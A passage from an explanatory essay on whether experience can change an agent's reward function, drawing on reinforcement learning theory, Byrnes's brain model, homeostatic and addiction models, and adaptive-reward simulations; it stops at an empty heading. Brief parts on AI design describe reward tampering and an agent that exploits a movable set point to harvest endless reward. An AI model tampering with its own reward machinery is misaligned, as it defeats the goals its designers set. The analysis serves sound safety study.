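# Can learning reshape the machinery that generates an agent's rewards?

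## What it means for learning to change a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a chess program or a robot that collects empty cans, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a single number, the reward. Neuroscientists use the same theory to describe learning in rats and people, which inspired many of its methods. In almost all of these accounts, one fixed part of the system determines how much reward each event brings, and everything else adjusts to get more of it. Whether that part stays fixed in real animals and AI systems is an open question, and it matters to anyone who hopes to give a machine a lasting goal by giving it a reward.

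### The parts of a learning agent

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard description. At each time step, the agent observes its state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions.

The reward function is the rule that turns a situation into a reward. The situation can include the agent's own inner state, such as hunger. In Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, for example, a can-collecting robot gets +1 for each can, −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 the rest of the time. The reward signal is the number the function produces at a given moment, such as the +1 when the robot collects a can. The reward machinery is the program or brain circuit that computes the reward. Textbooks often use "reward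 signal" for all three, but the distinction matters because the signal can vary from second to second while the function stays the same.

The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. Recharging gives the robot a reward of 0, but a trained robot with a low battery may well head for the charger because it can collect more cans after recharging. In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and could not exist without it. But agents choose by value, so an observer sees an agent's values in its choices and has to infer the rewards behind them.

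The agent improves its estimates by comparing what it predicted with what it got. The difference is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the agent had assigned to the state it just left, V(s′) is the value of the state it entered, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than predicted, and the agent raises V(s) by some fraction of δ. A negative δ lowers it. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and it has a counterpart in the brain. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, formerly of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a good deal of evidence suggests that dopamine carries the prediction error rather than the reward itself.

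### How a rat can come to prize a light

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times in a rat's cage, and a drop of sugar water follows a moment later. The rat's reward function returns 1 for sugar and 0 for the light, and it never changes. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the rat starts with all values at 0 and corrects its estimates by half of each error. Because the light is unpredictable, the value of the state before it stays close to 0, and we treat it as exactly 0 in the calculations below.

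On the first trial, the light has no value yet, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 when it appears. When the sugar arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the sugar, which the rat now half expects, produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the sugar arrives | Reward from the sugar |
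|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.79 | 0.125 | 1 |
| After many | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Sugar brings the rat a reward of 1 from the first day to the last. If the rat is now given a lever that switches on the light, it will press the lever even though the light has never brought any reward, and an onlooker will wrongly think it has developed a taste for light. A researcher who records dopamine will see the response to sugar shrink from 1 to nothing, and may wrongly conclude that sugar has stopped being rewarding.

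Removing the sugar helps distinguish a learned value from a changed reward. Once nothing follows the light, the next error is −1, the value of the light drops to 0.5, then to 0.25, then to 0.125, and the rat gradually stops pressing. If training had altered the reward function itself, so that the light now returned 0.5 in its own right, the error at the light would settle at 0.5 and the rat would keep pressing. The test is harder to interpret in real animals because they can take a long time to stop responding to a cue, and a slowly fading value looks for a while exactly like a changed reward. Still, a craving that appears or disappears is weak evidence of a change in the reward function until someone has ruled out a change in the value function.

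### Four kinds of change

A real change in the reward for an event can happen in several ways, which have very different consequences. We can write the reward as r = R(s, h; θ), where s is the outside situation, h is the agent's inner state at that moment, and θ (theta) stands for the settings of the machinery that generates the reward.

State dependence is the mildest case. A glass of water is delicious after a run but unappealing after three other glasses. Only the state h has changed, while the rule linking thirst and water to pleasure has stayed the same. Such a change can alter behaviour suddenly enough to be mistaken for learning. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses rats that sought out a lever linked with salt as soon as they were short of it. They had never found an intensely salty taste gratifying, so past rewards could not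 have taught them to do this.

Rescaling replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. This changes the strength or baseline of all rewards but not their order. Someone in a long flat mood may still prefer coffee to tea and friends to laundry, while getting less out of all four. Rescaling mostly preserves an agent's goals. If every reward doubles, every value doubles, and the best action stays the best. If every step brings an extra b in a task that never ends, every value rises by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For b = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is an increase of 10. The ranking of actions shifts only where the agent can end the task early, because a bonus for each step gives it a reason to continue.

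In a parameter change, experience durably changes one or a few of the settings in θ by a fixed rule. For example, someone who moves from Lagos to Oslo might find 17 degrees comfortable after a couple of winters, and still find it comfortable on a visit home. Only one setting has changed, their set point, which is the level of an inner variable that a regulating system acts to maintain. If the rule is fixed, the same move should change other people's set points in the same way.

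Learned reward content goes much further, because experience determines what is rewarding from a range of possibilities that nobody listed in advance. A gosling that hatches next to a farmer's boots may follow the boots. If being close to them is rewarding in itself, and not only because it predicts warmth or food, then the gosling's reward function now includes boots, which its genes don't describe.

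Telling these apart takes a series of tests. Suppose a rat works less hard for sugar than it did a month ago. An experimenter would first check that the sugar still arrives as reliably as before, because if it doesn't, a drop in value would explain the change. The next step is to make the rat as hungry as it was last month. If the old effort returns, the change was state dependence. If it doesn't, the experimenter can offer fat, water and company. If the rat has lost interest in all of them equally but still ranks them in the same order, that suggests rescaling. A tired rat might also work less for everything, so the experimenter should measure choices as well as effort. A lasting loss of interest in only sweet things suggests a parameter change, especially if every rat with the same history shows it. If reward content is learned, rats with different histories would work for different and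 arbitrary things, and would keep doing so even when those things lead to nothing else. Drug tolerance, a smaller response to the same dose after repeated exposure, could fit more than one of these categories, depending on what else fades with it.

In Sutton and Barto's formalism, the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a rat's pleasure in sugar depends on how much sugar it ate last year, then that amount belongs in the state, and the reward function that takes this larger state as input stays constant. In this sense, none of these is a change in the reward function, but they still differ in how much of the past the state has to include. A parameter change requires only a number or two, while learned reward content requires something more like a memory.

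### A brain in two parts

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the fixed reward function is a convention. They grant that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they draw the boundary of the agent so that this computation falls outside it, because it "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. No experiment on a rat could refute this convention, but an experiment could refute Byrnes's claim, which is about anatomy.

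Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), the second part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A deep neural network with random starting weights learns from scratch in this sense, and so does a blank flash drive, which has nothing to retrieve until somebody writes to it. The genome may still supply the learning rules and the wiring plan in any amount of detail. Byrnes calls the part that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and includes in it the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain). The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem,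 which works from birth, holds the innate drives and reflexes, and sends out the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

Byrnes holds that the steering part can still change, because it "definitely" contains what he calls idiosyncratic mutable variables. He points out that nearly every algorithm has variables that change. A video game, for example, tracks the player's health and inventory without learning anything. His stock example from biology is a connection in a rodent's brain that strengthens whenever the animal wins a fight. The connection acts as a tally for the rule "if you've won a lot of fights, be more aggressive". A similar circuit in rats raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages.

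Another of Byrnes's examples doesn't involve reward, but it gives a sense of how many adjustable numbers this kind of learning might need. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that directs the eyes, keeps maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and it can correct itself when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that aligning the three maps might take eight adjustable numbers, made up of horizontal and vertical scales and offsets, though he says he doesn't know the details.

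Byrnes offers two ways to tell such idiosyncratic variables from real learning. First, a learning algorithm may adjust hundreds or millions of parameters in response to its input, while an idiosyncratic variable may involve only a few, perhaps one. Second, a learning algorithm would probably work better if someone scaled it up, whereas it is hard to say what scaling up a fight counter would mean. He allows that some cases could in principle fall in between, but reports that every example of brain plasticity he has looked into was clearly one or the other.

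So his position allows state dependence, rescaling and any number of parameter changes. He denies, with the qualifier "as far as I can tell", that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain much or any learning from scratch. Finding a hypothalamic circuit that experience rewires would not refute his position, but it would be seriously challenged by a circuit that can come to encode any of a vast number of outcomes, depending on the animal's history.

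### What the evidence supports

Most of Byrnes's evidence concerns the learning part of the brain. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. He also notes that different areas of cortex have similar wiring, which makes sense if they all run one general learning algorithm. Finally, some layers of cells, in the cerebellum and elsewhere, seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, so downstream cells would have to learn to interpret their output before using it. Even if all of this is right and the cortex learns from scratch, the hypothalamus could still learn a great deal. For the hypothalamus and brainstem, his main argument is that newborn animals behave adaptively, and something has to be controlling that behaviour. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird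 and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

A system that is useful from birth doesn't, by definition, learn from scratch, but learning may still change it extensively. For example, a language model that has finished training is already useful, yet another round of training can alter billions of its weights, far more than a few adjustable settings. For the stability of a reward function, the number of things experience can alter matters far more than whether they began as random noise. Conditioned taste aversion may be a real case of this. An animal that falls ill a few hours after a meal comes to loathe its taste, and this can happen with a great many tastes. Byrnes has named this as a possible exception, or at least a grey case, if the brainstem or hypothalamus turns out to store the learned aversions.

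Critics of Byrnes have mostly disputed his claim that the cortex starts out useless, which he expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject. One commenter on the essay objected that neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to oriented edges even in animals that have never seen anything, and asked when a growing brain counts as "initialised". These are good objections to the 90 percent figure, but they don't bear on whether the steering part is fixed.

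Cell biology offers more direct support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases that classify neurons across the whole mouse brain by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but largely repeat the same cell types. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and some neighbouring regions have far more types, many of them found in only one small area. Chen and Macosko take this as a sign that evolution specified the steering circuits one by one, and they call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function. They also allow it some plasticity, since puberty, body fat or social dominance can change the relative strengths of innate drives. They compare this to updating the variables in business logic, which is code that implements particular rules, such as those for calculating tax.

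The atlases make it very plausible that the genome specifies much of the steering part. But they don't measure how many connections between those specialized cells change afterwards, which is the figure we would want here. Chen and Macosko also share Byrnes's vocabulary, including the software analogy, so their agreement with him on plasticity is more a shared interpretation than an independent discovery.

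### Learned inputs to an unlearned rule

Marblestone, who has done the most to bring Byrnes's theory to a wider audience, describes the steering subsystem in an essay for Asterisk as "relatively static". He describes it as a set of evolved rules with some plasticity, but far less than the cortex has. He then explains a part of the theory that makes the subsystem harder to call static.

People find things rewarding or painful that no innate rule could specify. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering part presumably produces the shame he would feel, but it has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which belong to the learning part. Each one learns to predict a particular thing that the steering part is about to do.

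Marblestone gave Patel an example. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, an innate detector responds and the person flinches, which counts against the reward. The detector responds only to skittering shapes. But an assessor also learns to predict flinches, and it can use anything the cortex represents. Because the neurons that represent "spider" predict flinches well, the assessor comes to rely on them. Hearing that there is a spider on one's back is then enough to trigger the steering part's response. As Marblestone put it, "In constructing the reward function, it has to use learned information."

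Whether the reward function has changed depends on whether the assessor counts as part of it. The steering part's own rule is the same as before, but a sentence about a spider, which once brought no reward either way, now brings a negative one. If the assessor is an input, the function is fixed while its inputs learn. If it is part of the reward machinery, then reward content has been learned without rewiring a single cell in the hypothalamus. Marblestone leans toward one reading in the essay and the other in the interview. How the assessor's errors get corrected matters more than the label. An assessor trains on what the steering part actually does, so a false alarm should fade when no flinch follows. In theory, though, the prediction itself could set off the flinch, which would then confirm the prediction, and the error may never be corrected.

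Songbirds may be the clearest case of a reward with learned content. In Marblestone's account in Asterisk, a young bird listens to an older tutor, stores a template of the tutor's song, and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to the template or fell further from it, so a bird with a different tutor would find different notes rewarding. Marblestone also reports that the same circuits suppress their error signals when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on the bird's state as well. Byrnes, however, says he doesn't know whether the template is innate, copied from adults, or something else.

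### Why a designer would want to know

Byrnes began studying the brain through his work on AI safety. He argues that a capable learning system will store its knowledge in huge, unlabelled structures that it built itself, and that the things people want from it, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, will be concepts somewhere inside those structures. Programmers can't easily write code that refers to a concept nobody can locate, but they can write a reward function. Because nearly everything else in the system will change, the reward function looks like the natural place to put whatever should stay fixed.

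Sutton and Barto describe the reward as the designer's way of communicating what the agent should achieve, and they warn that it must indicate what the designer actually wants. Even a designer who gets this right at first depends on the reward function staying the same. If it changes, the agent's values will change too, because they are predictions of reward. Chen and Macosko make a related point about animals, arguing that if an animal's surroundings change and its reward function no longer serves it, the learning part will efficiently pursue the wrong goals.

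How bad this is depends on the kind of change. A designer can specify state dependence in advance and test it, and can mostly tolerate rescaling. Parameter changes need more care, but a designer who knows which parameters can change can limit each one. Learned reward content has no such list of parameters, and the designer could predict what the function will contain only by knowing what the agent will experience. If the agent can access its own reward machinery, there is also a risk of reward tampering, in which the agent alters the function or its inputs to change the reward.

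Marblestone writes that the comparison with brains is limited because developers do not train language models with anything like a steering subsystem. If such models are enough for general intelligence, he writes, Byrnes's theory offers little help in making them safe. But the concern that learning could change the rewards doesn't depend on the theory. Many developers train language models against a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's outputs, so the machinery that issues the reward is itself learned.

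## Computational models in which reward depends on history

In the formula r = R(s, h; θ), reward can depend on the agent's inner state h and on the settings θ of its reward machinery. Models from neuroscience, economics and machine learning specify how. Most are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how easily one kind of change can be mistaken for another.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

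Physiologists have long described the body as a regulator that corrects departures from set points, but this doesn't explain how an animal learns the complicated behaviour that gets it fed. Reinforcement learning explains the behaviour but takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join the two. They call the distance between the body's state and its set points the drive, D, and define the reward for an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the drive:

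D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here hᵢ is the level of one regulated variable, such as blood glucose or body temperature, hᵢ* is its set point, and k is the amount the outcome adds to that level. The exponents n and m set the shape of the drive curve. With one regulated variable and with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. The table gives the reward for the same meal, which adds 3 units, in four situations.

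| Level before the meal | Set point | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 9 | 14 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 4 | 21 |

Suppose an animal's set point is 10, a meal raises its level by 3, and its reward is the resulting drop in the squared gap between set point and level. At level 4 the meal gives a reward of 27, while at level 9 it overshoots the set point and gives −3. This difference is ordinary state dependence. If the set point then moves to 14, the same meal at level 9 gives 21. But an animal whose set point is still 10 also gets 21 at level 5, because the gap is 5 in both cases. For a gap g and a meal of size k, the reward is g² − (g − k)² = k(2g − k), so for a given meal it depends only on the gap. Measuring only how hard the animal works for food therefore can't distinguish a raised set point from ordinary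 hunger. An experimenter would have to measure the level itself, or feed the animal back to its old level and see whether it stops eating there.

With m = 1, the drives for different needs add up, so hunger has no effect on the reward for water. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, which makes one need dampen the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 2 units short of water and has no other needs gets a reward of 4 for drinking those 2 units. If it is also 3 units short of food, the same drink gives a reward of only √97 − 9, or about 0.85. An animal could therefore lose interest in water because it is hungry. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) later applied the theory to dopamine recordings in the study of salt appetite.

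Defining reward as relief seems to invite abuse, since an animal could starve itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this doesn't pay if the animal discounts later rewards. Writing Dₜ for the drive at time t, the discounted total of all rewards works out as

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low, which makes seeking reward the same task as staying healthy. If γ were 1, only the first and last drives would count, and a dangerous detour in between would not lower the total. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount the future at all. Their proof assumes fixed set points, though, and the guarantee becomes much weaker once an animal can move them.

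### Changes that leave the set point alone

An animal can behave as if its set point has moved even when the set point is fixed. Ethanol injections lower an animal's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, a distinctive cue preceded each daily injection, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Theories of allostasis attribute this kind of anticipation to a shift in the set point ahead of the expected demand. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the pattern in a simulated agent whose set point never moved. The agent could either start warming itself at the cue or do nothing, and it learned to warm itself because that kept its temperature closer to normal over the following hours. So an animal can become tolerant to a drug through learning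 alone, without any change to its reward function.

Tasty food can also make the set point appear to have moved. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's level. Suppose each bite adds 1 unit, the set point is 10, and the reward before any bonus is the drop in squared distance from the set point. With ordinary food, the animal stops at 10 because the next bite would bring 0 − 1 = −1. With T = 5, that bite brings 4, the one after it brings 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, and another bite brings nothing once the level reaches 12. In their simulations, agents with tasty food settled above the set point. This looks the same as a higher set point until the tasty food is removed and the level drifts back to the original one.

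Digestion is slow, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, long before it has changed the animal's blood chemistry, so Keramati and Gutkin replace k with an estimate based on taste and smell. This explains why, in an old experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, whose sweetness leads to an overestimate of what it does for the body. Keramati and Gutkin leave open whether the estimates come from evolution or experience. If they come from experience, they raise the same difficulty as Byrnes's Thought Assessors, because learning changes what is rewarding while the central rule stays the same.

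### Cocaine as an error that learning can't remove

Models of addiction disagree about whether drugs alter the reward function at all. In the best-known one, they don't. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from the idea that dopamine carries the prediction error. With a natural reward the error fades, as it did for the rat with its sugar water, but cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the dose was expected. Redish therefore adds a drug term to the error, written here as c because D already stands for drive. For a delay of one step, his equation is

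δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + c, c}

Because of the maximum, δ never falls below c, however high the drug's value has climbed. In one of Redish's simulations, the drug brought an ordinary reward of 1 and a c of 0.025. If the agent corrects its estimates by half of each error, every dose adds at least 0.0125 to the value of whatever led to it, so 80 doses add at least 1. The drug's early appeal comes from r and the later compulsion from c. Redish points out that this produces a transition to addiction without sensitization or tolerance to dopamine.

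The term c differs from an extra reward, which the value function would learn to expect, making the error vanish. Attempts to copy the model can easily lose this distinction. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite Redish and train agents on a version of the computer game Snake that includes a "drug" fruit. The drug gives a larger reward than the normal seed but makes the snake much longer and the game harder. This is a badly chosen reward that never changes, rather than a corrupted error signal. The agents did worse with the drug available and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. The experiment also fails to meet the paper's own condition for addiction. On an 8 × 8 board with a starting length of 4, the condition requires (k − 1)/γ to exceed 60, where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's. The experiment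 that was supposed to meet it used k = 6 and γ = 0.9, which gives about 5.6.

Redish's model makes several predictions that distinguish it from an explanation based only on a strong liking for cocaine. Demand for the drug should become less sensitive to price. As the price rose in his simulations, drug use fell about half as steeply as use of a natural reward, and the gap should widen with experience. The model also predicts that an experienced animal should show two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a predictable natural reward produces a burst only at the cue. Redish cites recordings from rats that show both bursts. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) describes the evidence in humans as more equivocal. Clark also raises the more basic problem that the model implies only drugs can be addictive, since gambling puts no chemical into the brain and a gambler's prediction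 errors should therefore fade like any others.

The most distinctive prediction is that blocking should not occur with cocaine. In blocking, a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food arrives as expected and there is no error to learn from. With cocaine there should always be an error, so the rat should learn about the tone anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur (*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, 2007). Jaffe and colleagues (2014) later reported no blocking in rats that responded heavily for nicotine.

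Panlilio and colleagues' cocaine result is strong evidence against a large c, but c could still be small. With c = 0.025 and the same learning rate as before, each pairing would add only 0.0125 to the value of the new cue, compared with about 0.5 for the first pairing with an unexpected drug. In a short experiment, researchers could easily mistake such slow learning for complete blocking.

Redish himself called values that grow forever "highly unlikely". One of his suggested repairs is to multiply every reward and every drug surge by a factor that shrinks by 1 percent with each dose. After 100 doses, the factor is about 0.37. The surges from a lifetime of doses then add up to at most 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, so the values stay finite. But the factor weakens the rewards of food and company along with the drug, so the repaired model, unlike the original, changes the reward function by rescaling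 it.

### Cocaine as a moving baseline

Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), a group that included Keramati, made a durable change of this kind central to their model. They started from Redish's account and moved it to a form of learning that measures each reward against a baseline ρ (rho), which is normally the agent's average reward per step:

δ = r − ρ + V(s′) − V(s)

In their model, long exposure to cocaine raises the baseline. If the baseline has risen by as much as the drug term c, the two cancel and a fully expected dose produces no error. The model therefore predicts that blocking can occur with cocaine. It also predicts that long exposure makes animals more impulsive about rewards unrelated to drugs.

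The reason is that each step of waiting now subtracts more from a reward's value. For example, an agent might choose between 4 units after one step and 10 units after five. With ρ = 1, the small reward is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and the large one 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent waits. With ρ = 2, they are worth 2 and 0, so it takes the small one. The only change is that every step brings one unit less than before, so rescaling alone can reverse choices between outcomes that take different amounts of time.

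A second family of models has set points. *Transition to drug addiction* (Ahmed and Koob, 2005) describes an animal that takes cocaine to close the gap between the actual responsiveness of its reward system and a desired level. Heavy use lowers the actual responsiveness, which widens the gap. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017), the set point changes instead. Each infusion quickly raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity, and slowly raises its set point, which slowly falls during abstinence. Since the homeostatic reward depends only on the gap, a lowered level and a raised set point make cocaine more rewarding in the same way, just as levels of 5 and 9 did in the table. The models describe different changes in the brain, but behaviour alone may not reveal which has occurred.

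Keramati and colleagues describe in words how the set point drifts between fixed upper and lower limits. A toy version shows how this drift can explain why rats with long daily access to cocaine take more and more of it, while rats with one hour a day don't. Suppose the set point rises by 7 units for each hour of access and falls by 1 for each hour without. One hour a day raises it by 7, and the remaining 23 hours more than undo that. Three hours raise it by 21, which the other 21 hours exactly cancel. With six hours it rises by 42 and falls by 18, so it ends each day 24 units higher until it reaches its upper limit. The break-even point was also three hours in Keramati and colleagues' simulations, and they predict that rats moved from six hours to three would neither recover nor get worse.

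The model also separates a learned value from a changed reward in a way an experiment could test. In one simulation, heavy users had ten days with a lever that no longer delivered cocaine, and they stopped pressing it, even after a free dose. A clinician could reasonably have concluded that the treatment had worked. The simulated users no longer expected the drug, but their set point was still high. When the lever worked again, they returned to their old intake within a single six-hour session.

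Keramati and colleagues also predicted that a rat with a higher set point should start working for cocaine at a lower dose and reach a higher maximum rate of infusions. Data from 17 rats showed the expected relationship. In another test, they let 21 rats take 1 mg doses for an hour, then cut the dose to 0.125 mg without warning. Earlier regulatory models, including Ahmed and Koob's, predicted a smooth change to a faster rate, because an animal in those models takes a dose whenever its level drops below a threshold. In the new model, the animal expects a large dose, so it waits until its level is well below the set point. When the dose turns out to be small, it has to take more in quick succession to get back up. The rats did show a brief burst, with the first two gaps between infusions significantly shorter than later ones.

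These results support the idea that rats regulate their level and plan around the dose they expect. They are weaker evidence that the set point moves, since individual rats could have had different set points from the start, and the dose-cutting test took place within two hours. Keramati and colleagues concede that they have no objective measure of the gap other than the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. Their model also makes cocaine rewarding only to an animal below its set point, so nearly every laboratory rat would need to have a deficit before its first dose. Keramati and colleagues suggest that barren cages might cause this deficit, and cite studies in which rats with company and things to do took fewer drugs.

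The set-point account explains the steady rhythm of drug-taking better than Redish's model does. A rat that had only learned a high value for the lever would keep pressing after it had had enough and then stop for too long, but real rats space their doses evenly. Redish acknowledged that his model left out this adjustment of drug levels. The two mechanisms are compatible, though, since a drug could inflate its own learned value while also raising the set point.

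### What a larger state settles

We can treat each of these reward functions as fixed if we include the history in the state, as with the rat's pleasure in sugar. In the table of meals, one formula, (h* − h)² − (h* − h − k)², covers all four cases if the state includes the set point. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the general result that any agent whose reward function varies with its inner condition is mathematically equivalent to an agent with one reward function and a larger state.

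The argument is correct. It shows that an agent can coherently have changing rewards, and that the standard theory of optimal behaviour still applies to it. But the argument works equally well for every possible history. A gosling that has imprinted on a pair of boots has a fixed reward function if we write it as "stay near whatever moved beside you on your first day". This makes the boots part of the state instead of the function, which doesn't help a designer predict what the gosling will follow.

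The agent also has to be able to learn about the larger state. An animal that can't sense its own set point can't tell why the same meal gives a reward of −3 one month and 21 another. The number of states also grows quickly. If any square on a 49-square grid might be a robot's goal, the robot faces 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations of position and goal, compared with 49 positions once it has settled on a goal. Gershman gives this as a reason for an agent to pick a goal first and then work out separately how to reach it. The drawback is that the agent may stick with a bad goal for too long, as people often do.

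The most serious gap appears when the agent can influence the variable we added to the state. For example, an animal at level 4 with a set point of 10 has a drive of 36. If it can change either number, and the reward counts any fall in drive, it can earn 36 by eating 6 units or by lowering its set point to 4. Lowering the set point may be much less work, but the animal will then feel satisfied while it starves.

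We could try to prevent this by rewarding only changes in the level, so that moving the set point earns no reward in itself. An animal whose level and set point are both 10 then has nothing to gain from eating, but it can raise its set point to 14, eat 4 units and collect a reward of 16. It can then return the set point to 10, burn off the 4 units and collect another 16. Each cycle earns 32, and the animal can repeat it forever. Keramati and Gutkin's proof no longer rules this out, because the animal can create a need by raising its set point without losing any reward.

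Both animals have a reward function that is completely fixed when defined over the larger state. But they can now act on one of its inputs, which the designer meant to be a standard for judging their actions. Keeping an agent's goals stable depends on how many variables experience can alter and on which of them the agent itself can influence. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, the simulated rat moves its own set point with every infusion only as a side effect, but an agent that understood the connection could do so on purpose.

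### When an adapting reward helps

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker propose that evolution produced a changing reward function, despite the problems it causes, because the reward signal has a limited range. They treat evolution as a designer that chooses how happy each outcome makes an animal, under two constraints. Happiness has upper and lower limits, and the animal can't distinguish very similar levels of it.

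Suppose a reward circuit can produce only ten distinguishable strengths of reward, and a forager might bring home anything from 0 to 1,000 berries a day. If the circuit spreads its strengths evenly, each one covers 100 berries, so a patch that yields 520 and one that yields 560 feel the same. If it concentrates them between 500 and 600, each covers 10 berries, and the better patch feels four steps better, but every harvest above 600 feels equally good. When the forager moves somewhere richer, the range therefore has to move too, which is a parameter change in the terms used here, and a harvest of 560 that used to please will now disappoint. Rayo and Becker derive both habituation and comparison with others in this way, because an animal's own past and its neighbours' results are good evidence of where the range should be.

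Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), give a different reason, which has to do with exploration. They reward simulated agents with a weighted sum of three parts:

happiness = w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare

Objective is the reward from the task itself. Expect compares the outcome with what the agent had predicted, and Compare measures it against an aspiration level. Agents with the extra terms were less happy by this measure, but they learned faster and collected more objective reward in many environments. The comparisons pushed them to explore. If the aspiration level is 0.7, Compare contributes −0.7 on each visit to an empty square, so familiar squares soon look worse than unfamiliar ones, whose value is still 0. But the agents did badly when comparison went unchecked or when they had too many similar options.

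Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, add a fourth term, which they call pain. Their agents live on a 7 × 7 grid with food in one square. In one version, the food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps. Each step counts as noxious if the happiness formula gives a negative number and harmless otherwise. A small statistical model turns the sequence of these labels into a probability that the agent is in pain, and the agent's reward is its happiness minus a multiple of that probability.

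With the settings for normal pain, a single noxious step after a calm period raises the probability of pain from near zero to about 67 percent, and one harmless step brings it back to about 7 percent. With the settings for chronic pain, noxious steps are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so they give no information about its pain, and the probability stays at about 78 percent whatever happens. Chronic pain in this model therefore subtracts a constant from every reward.

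When the food moved, the best agents with only the objective reward and no pain spent an average of 1,587 of their 5,000 steps at the food. Normal pain raised this to 3,102 and chronic pain to 4,143. But the agents with chronic pain accumulated negative well-being over their whole lives. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.7 on food and 0.9 on pain gets 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.78, or almost 0, at the food and −0.7 everywhere else. Petrowski and Gašić compare this with the temporary relief from painkillers or addictive drugs.

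Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that doesn't end early, but it can speed up the search for that behaviour, for the same reason that comparison does. If untried actions start with a value of 0, a steady penalty makes everything the agent has already tried look worse. The results fit this explanation: in the version where the food stays put, agents that already compared their rewards with an aspiration level scored about the same without pain (2,272), with normal pain (2,269) and with chronic pain (2,270).

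The scores come from the best agents found in a search through more than 300,000 reward functions for each version of the task, and the groups with pain had an extra weight to tune. Among agents whose rewards combined the objective and expectation terms, those with chronic pain also produced the worst results. The settings of the pain model never change during an agent's life either, so these simulations show that a reward can usefully depend on recent history, but not that an agent benefits when experience lastingly changes the reward rule.

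### Agents that choose their own rewards

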